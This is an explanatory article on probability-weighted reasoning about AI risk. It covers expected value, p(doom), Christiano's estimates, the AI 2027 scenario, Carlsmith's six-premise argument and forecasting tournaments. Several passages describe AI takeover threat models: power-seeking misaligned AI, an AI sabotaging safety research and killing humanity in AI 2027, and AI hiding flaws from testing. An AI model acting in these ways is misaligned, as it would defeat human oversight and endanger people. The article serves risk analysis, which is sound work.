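# Probability-weighted reasoning about AI outcomes and attitudes to risk and reward

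## Outcomes, probabilities and expected value

Probability-weighted reasoning about artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of listing the ways AI development could turn out, assigning each a probability, and judging choices by weighing the outcomes together. The outcomes range from human extinction to very long and prosperous lives. Researchers, company leaders, economists and philosophers use this reasoning to consider whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and how fast to go. Their probabilities often differ by a factor of ten or more. People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about what to do, because the answer also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, and for whom.

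### Credences and distributions

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who knows that a bag holds four red marbles and one blue one should have a credence of 80% that the first marble drawn will be red, because four of the five marbles are red. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so a credence about its effects is a judgement, and two careful people can reach different credences from the same evidence.

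The usual way to measure a credence is to ask about bets. A person who has a 50% credence that a coin will land heads, and who neither seeks nor avoids risk, will pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. The essay *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, from the online forum LessWrong, points out that this test fails for an apocalypse. One reason is that the winner would not be alive to spend the money. Comparing the catastrophe with a random draw avoids the need for a payout. A 10% credence in a catastrophe means finding it about as believable as drawing the only blue marble from a bag of ten.

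Credences also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. That person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability. This requirement is weak, because a person can meet it by giving catastrophe a probability of 1% or 90%, as long as the rest goes to no catastrophe.

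A distribution of outcomes is a list of possible futures, each with a probability. The futures must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

### A toy example

Comparing choices requires a probability and a utility for each outcome. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected value of a choice is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of probability times utility. The invented figures below compare the status quo, which is given a utility of 1, with going ahead with AI, under two opinions about how much better the good outcome would be.

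| Outcome of going ahead | Probability | Utility, large gain | Probability × utility | Utility, small gain | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 75% | 3 | 2.25 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| No great change | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 2.40 | | 0.94 |

Going ahead has an expected value of 2.4 with the large gain, far above the status quo, and about 0.94 with the small gain, a little below the status quo. The two opinions therefore support opposite choices, even though both include the same 10% chance of catastrophe.

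Going ahead has the higher expected value if the chance of the good outcome times what people would gain exceeds the chance of catastrophe times what they would lose. In the large-gain case, 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 exceeds 0.10 × 1 = 0.1, so going ahead is better. In the small-gain case, 0.75 × 0.05 is about 0.04, which is less than 0.1, so going ahead is worse. The utilities affect these results only through the differences between them. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and adding 10 to every utility in the table and to the status quo would change neither result.

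The cutoff risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still recommended under a given model. It can be found by keeping the probability of no great change at 15% and moving probability from the good outcome to catastrophe until the expected value falls to 1. The cutoff is about 57% with the large gain and about 4% with the small gain. Risks of 10% and 30% both lie between these cutoffs, so if one person expects the large gain and another the small one, agreeing on which risk is correct would not change either person's recommendation.

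The example makes the status quo look safer than it is by treating life without advanced AI as a certainty worth exactly 1. That choice also has a probability distribution over outcomes, including wars, pandemics and cures for diseases.

### The most likely outcome, the median and the mean

People who ask what will "probably" happen want the most likely outcome. The median is the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome to the best, pass 50%. The mean is the expected value. In a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, all three are the same.

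In the small-gain case of the toy distribution, the most likely outcome and the median are both worth 1.05, since the two worse outcomes together have only a 25% probability. That is better than the status quo, but the mean is worse, because a one-in-ten chance of losing everything outweighs a three-in-four chance of a slight improvement. A person can therefore consistently believe that AI will probably go well and that building it is a bad bet.

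A long tail at the top has the reverse effect. If the good outcome in the large-gain case is split into a 70% chance of a future worth 3 and a 5% chance of one worth 100, the most likely outcome and the median stay at 3, but the mean rises from 2.4 to 7.25. Most of that mean comes from a future the person thinks very unlikely, and a small change to its probability or value would change the mean a great deal.

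Medians and means can also summarize the credences of a group. If five people put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median answer is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. These figures are separate from the median and mean of the outcomes that any one of the five expects.

### Diminishing returns, risk aversion and whose interests count

The utilities 3 and 1.05 could describe the same physical future. Suppose the good outcome multiplies everyone's income by nine. Economists usually assume diminishing marginal utility, meaning each further unit of wealth or life adds less utility than the one before. A simple formula with this property sets utility equal to the square root of income, measured in multiples of today's income, so a ninefold income has a utility of 3. Someone who thinks extra money does very little for people who are already comfortable may give the same ninefold income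 a utility of 1.05.

Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. Diminishing marginal utility is enough to produce it. A person with the square-root formula would choose a certain fourfold income over a coin flip between a ninefold income and nothing. The coin flip has the higher average, 4.5 against 4, but its expected utility is only 1.5, while the certain option has a utility of 2. Some more cautious people also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and might refuse a gamble even when it has the higher expected utility. Such a person could prefer a certain 1 to the 2.4 in the toy example.

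Expected value also depends on whose utility is added up. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. For people alive today, extinction would mean losing the decades they have left, while a good outcome might add many more. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of all later generations. Mogensen argues in the philosophical paper *Doomsday rings twice* that even small changes in the risk of an existential catastrophe deserve enormous weight because so many people could exist in the future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

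In the toy example, the impersonal view increases the loss from catastrophe relative to the status quo. It may also increase the potential gain, if AI would open up a future that humanity could not otherwise reach, so the view alone does not determine whether to go ahead.

### The term p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term probably first appeared in May 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, where many members of the "rationalist" community, people interested in sound reasoning, discuss such questions. Tyler thought people had consistently overestimated p(doom), and he suspected that those who predicted disaster wanted attention or a heroic role. He gave the example of the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of one half in a book and, Tyler said, got noticed for it.

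For more than a decade, the term p(doom) remained shorthand, and something of a joke, among rationalists and AI researchers. It became widely known in 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and well-known scientists began to warn the public. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* dates the change to an open letter that researchers signed that year. The idea reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology when used inside an AI laboratory, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a drug or an aeroplane, which almost nobody would board at those odds.

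The word "doom" adds to the confusion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained to general readers that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The essay *Disambiguating Doom* separates the death of billions, the extinction of humanity, and the loss of a large part of the future's potential value. The first and third can happen separately. A plague could kill half of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild within a few centuries, while a permanent world dictatorship might kill far fewer people and do more lasting damage.

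*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity could recover. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population across a wide area but leaves recovery possible, and cites the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. An existential risk is one from which humanity could never regain its full potential. The review's AI examples include extinction, permanent disempowerment by advanced systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can dislodge.

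### One person, several figures

The estimates that Paul Christiano published in April 2023 show how much the choice of event matters. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models, or getting them to do what people intend. Fortune (2023) reported that he said on a podcast that spring that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level, and that he also put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. He wrote the breakdown because people had misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete.

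| Event | Christiano's credence, 2023 | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

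The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is counted in all three. Subtracting the 20% from the 46% leaves 26%, which means that in more than half of Christiano's ruined futures, most people are still alive ten years on. A journalist reporting his p(doom) in 2023 could fairly have quoted 20%, 22% or 46%.

Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. Christiano's allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. In the discussion below the post, he considered a world with no such effort, and his 15% for takeover by human-built systems rose to about 50%. However, he doubted that "no effort" was a clear enough idea to support a firm number. Another participant replied with 31% for doom, 36% for a fine future, and 33% for something that would fit none of the participant's categories. Few published estimates include a category for unforeseen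 outcomes.

Christiano described these figures as best guesses with half a significant figure of precision, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his daily work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

His more recent figures use much shorter time spans. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later, Christiano said that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The rise from 4% looks like a real change of mind, because the time span is the same and the event is nearly the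 same. He also gave a 20% figure that month, according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, but for a broader event, so it does not mark a further rise. In that event, misaligned AI ends normal life for his listeners within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

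## Building a distribution from scenarios and chains of steps

There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so anyone who wants a probability of catastrophe has to build it from argument. Some people write a scenario, a single story of how events might unfold. Others list the steps a catastrophe would require and multiply their probabilities. A scenario is one path among the many that a distribution covers, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

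### AI 2027 and its dates

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. AI systems approach full automation of coding at a leading American company in early 2027, and within about a year they have improved themselves into superintelligence. China steals a copy, which narrows the American lead. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they don't slow down, and the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months and switch to a safer design, and humanity survives.

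The authors thought the race ending more likely. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in episode 50 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026) that they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. They wanted to include as much detail as they could while staying plausible, and they knew many of the details were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the AI having the particular goals it has in the story.

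Choosing the most likely event at every point does not solve this problem. Lifland's example is a surprising event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics could then have attacked each one as improbable.

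When the team began writing AI 2027 in early 2024, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2027 for human-level AI. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 in the title because changing the date would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and because they all still saw it as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

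*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave very wide forecasts for when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050, leaving a 10% chance on each side. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

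The most likely year comes before the median in forecasts like these because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive decades late. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

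The table lists both men's medians for that level of AI, taken from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

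AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction and moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. That summer, the group shortened its forecasts slightly more and judged that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. It also said that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the real dates later.

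Many readers had taken the storyline for a prediction. When the authors published longer forecasts around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported a retreat, and the Guardian ran a headline about a leading expert delaying the timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project replied that some of these articles wrongly implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and that others compared the old most likely year with new medians. Comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year of 2027 with his new median of December 2030 suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half years and his most likely year by about one. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

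### Carlsmith's six premises

Unlike a storyline, a chain of steps gives an overall probability of catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the most influential chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power would help them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so if such systems had goals their makers did not intend, they would have a reason to seek power over people.

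Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones were true, so he could validly multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
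| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. One is for the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith expected perfect safety to be very hard to achieve, but he was less sure that dangerous systems would look good enough for anyone to use, since ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the AI actively hid them. The other is for the growth of the damage. He noted that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of all of humanity losing power. He thought a world that had already suffered that much harm might finally act, though he was far from certain it would.

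Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit the premises exactly. In a May 2022 note, he raised his total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the individual premises. Progress in AI could account for much of such a rise. Someone who now considers feasibility and incentives settled, and so sets both at 100%, gets 9.9% using his other four numbers.

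Small changes to the probability of every step have a large effect on the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 65% give 7.5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises his total to 12%, while subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence that a premise deserves 40% rather than 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whichever considerations were on his mind.

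### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake he thinks people tend to make in arguments of this kind. His colleague Nate Soares raised this objection to Carlsmith's estimate, arguing that people hesitate to give any single step a probability of 95% or more, so a longer list of steps produces a lower answer almost regardless of the subject. He added that a chain describes only one of the many ways that disaster could happen.

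Part of the problem is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If control is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if control is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each safeguard separately will say 50% every time and multiply to get 12.5%. But the failure of one safeguard is strong evidence that control is hard, so the chance of failure should rise to 82% for the second safeguard and 89% for the third. The correct answer is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

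Carlsmith had listed these dangers himself. He replied that a short argument can hide how many things must go wrong, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak evidence, because he was by then used to thinking with the original six premises.

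Carlsmith accepted that there are other paths to catastrophe, and treated his product as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He also left out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. These omissions could matter a great deal, since three independent paths with a 5% risk each would give a combined risk of 14%. Paul Christiano's 2023 breakdown gave a 46% chance that humanity ruins its future, and AI takeover made up less than half of that. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat Carlsmith's 5% as the total risk from AI. It doesn't establish any particular higher figure, because each additional path needs its own argument and probability.

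### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end. They begin with a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might escape, and find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
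- **Cultural plateau:** people ban or abandon the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity dies only if all four escapes fail, so the probability of doom is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the escapes above it have failed. Someone who gives every escape a 50% chance of working gets a 6% risk of doom. With a 30% chance for each, the risk is 24%, and with 10% it is 66%.

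Kate Vredenburgh's reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), calls this a reversal of the usual reasoning, which assumes that humanity will survive and looks for ways it might not. The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, however, since his premises can also be read as six chances of escape, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. But people may supply different numbers when asked about escapes. Someone asked whether a worldwide ban on advanced AI will succeed may say 10%, which puts a 90% chance of failure into the product, without feeling that they have made an extreme claim. Reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the estimated risk in Carlsmith's version but raises it here.

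The two arguments also cover different periods. Carlsmith stopped at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues told their critics that they were considering failures of alignment over thousands of years. Someone who holds the same views about the technology in both cases should estimate a higher risk over the longer period, because an escape that works for fifty years may not last for a thousand.

### Which average to use

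People who doubt their own numbers often try several and average the results. The choice of average can then matter as much as the numbers. Froolow's 2022 forum essay *Dissolving AI Risk* used a version of Carlsmith's chain and reached a risk of only 1.6%. Froolow collected many people's estimates for each step and repeatedly drew combinations at random. One low estimate is enough to make the whole product small, so most combinations gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. The 1.6% was a geometric average of these results.

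Suppose there are two bags of 100 marbles, one with a single blue marble and the other with 50, and a coin toss decides which bag to draw from. All 200 marbles are equally likely to be drawn and 51 are blue, so the chance of drawing blue is 25.5%. This is the arithmetic mean of 1% and 50%, their sum divided by two. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 7.1%. Anyone who used the geometric mean to price tickets that pay $100 on blue would charge $7.10 and lose about $18 a ticket on average.

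The arithmetic mean is also the right one for decisions under uncertainty about the risk, for the same reason. Someone who gives equal credence to a model with a 1% risk and a model with a 50% risk has a 25.5% credence in catastrophe, and should use that number in an expected-value calculation. If their cutoff risk were 15%, using the geometric mean would lead them to take a gamble that they should refuse, given their own beliefs.

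In Carlsmith's chain, uncertainty about a premise does not by itself make catastrophe less likely. Suppose someone cannot decide whether the premise on the difficulty of building safe systems deserves 10% or 70%, which average to Carlsmith's own 40%. The chain gives a probability of catastrophe of 1.3% in the first case and 9% in the second. The arithmetic mean of these results is 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's original result, while their geometric mean is 3.4%. If the person is also unsure about other premises, and the high values tend to go together, as they would if AI is hard to control, the arithmetic mean will be higher than 5.1%.

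Geometric averages are easier to justify when the numbers come from different forecasters, each with evidence that the others lack. Even then, averaging the odds is better than averaging the probabilities. The geometric mean of 1% and 50% is 7.1% for catastrophe, but the corresponding figure for survival is 70.4%, and the two add up to only about 77%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 9.1% for catastrophe and 90.9% for survival. A decision-maker who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right, but has no idea which, should still use the arithmetic mean, 25.5%.

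Froolow's low figure correctly reflects that most combinations of the estimates imply a small risk. If the danger is concentrated in a few of the possible worlds, evidence about which world we are in would be very valuable. Until someone has that evidence, an overall estimate of the risk must include the dangerous worlds at their full probability.

### What the models can and cannot show

A chain of steps is most useful for finding out where people disagree. If someone accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, and puts that at 90%, the total rises from 5% to 12%. If they also raise the 40% for the growth of the damage to 90%, the total rises to 26%. Two people with totals of 5% and 26% can compare their figures for each step to see which two questions to argue about and what sort of evidence would bear on them, which they couldn't learn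 from the totals alone.

The result also depends on what the builders left out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, a critique of the coding forecast, argues that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Lifland had allowed for this in 2025 by choosing a median of 2030, although his more detailed model gave 2028. He and Jurkovic later found a programming error that had moved that model's median by about nine months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models that December and put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because its builders now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

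Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models are independent. In summer 2026, AI Futures Project estimated the date of full coding automation in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up engineers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

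Some critics reject the method of multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps, arguing that no valid deductive model of AI catastrophe exists. People who accept the method still have to judge the probability of each step, and their judgement depends partly on whom they talk to. Carlsmith warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it.

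## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and panels collect probabilities from a more varied group than one researcher's friends and colleagues, give everyone the same definitions, and try to reward accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022 and has run a panel that forecasts the course of AI since mid-2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

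The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions such as who will win a foreign election. The others were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout,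 and the institute offered prizes for good explanations.

The experts were not a random sample. The institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. According to figures that readers discussed in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken existential risk seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thought the dropouts had little effect on the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds.

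### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

For the short-run questions, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 20%, 0.20 from reporting 0%, and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

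Organisers cannot wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore proposed "intersubjective" measures, which score people on how well they predict one another's answers. The tournament used a version called reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had set out in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into independent groups and pay each person more the closer they come to the other group's median. If the other group works hard and has no known bias, the best guess at its median is also the best guess at the truth.

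The method can fail if people expect little effort from each other. In the paper's example, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. They could also all answer 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and believes that careful work leads to the same number, then only the careful answer can win the prize. This is why the method relies on people with strong records.

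Shared bias is harder to deal with, because someone who thinks superforecasters are complacent about AI will earn more by predicting a complacent median than by giving their own view. Karger and colleagues answer that nobody should expect bias from forecasters with proven records. But those records come from short-run questions, and part of the disagreement is about whether they carry over to AI in 2100.

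The paper also reports a test of the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for being closest to the true outcome, another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored on the outcome. Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to make people take nearly as much care as a prize for accuracy does. But the experiment lasted less than four weeks, so it can't establish that the superforecasters' median for 2100 is worth matching.

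In the tournament, participants gave their own beliefs about long-run risks without reward, and the published medians come mainly from these unrewarded beliefs. Participants also separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who predicted well tended to give lower risks. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores for these predictions, called reciprocal scores, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

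### What the participants predicted

The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

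The figures for extinction from AI and from all causes are easy to mix up. At one point in the podcast, Karger gave the all-cause figures, 6% and 1%, as the figures for AI. The two expert figures also come from different groups. About 30 AI specialists supplied the 3% for AI, while the 6% for all causes is the median for experts in all the fields, so subtracting one from the other does not give the experts' estimate of extinction from other causes.

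Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but they thought nuclear weapons were only about one-fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. They and the experts almost agreed on the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, at roughly 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Forecasters can start from a long record of asteroid impacts, and the large differences between the two groups were on risks that have no such record.

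Some of the gap on AI came from different views about how soon the technology would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that changes the world as much, had arisen by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold difference. The follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause, so the increases may be slightly too large.

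Neither group changed its views much after four months of argument, with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that fitted their views when any risk of being proved wrong was far off. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The institute later ran a separate study of sceptics and worried forecasters to find the source of the disagreement.

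Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. The institute found that members of the public put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probability or already held views on the subject.

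### The accuracy check in 2025

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

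Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

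Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters were also closer on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. They had expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on the first but less accurate on the second.

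Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would also predict no AI catastrophe, and would look accurate every year until one happened. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

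In the same check, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The participants' accuracy so far gives little reason to prefer either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

The experts gave the four AI results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is some reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022. But the results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent tests. They also test what AI can do, while an estimate of extinction depends on what very capable AI would do to people. The groups still disagreed about that when they assumed AGI by 2070.

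More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an early and influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks the same people new questions in regular waves. It began in mid-2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

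Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most early forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median therefore doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how wide a range of outcomes a typical expert thinks possible. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard math problems.

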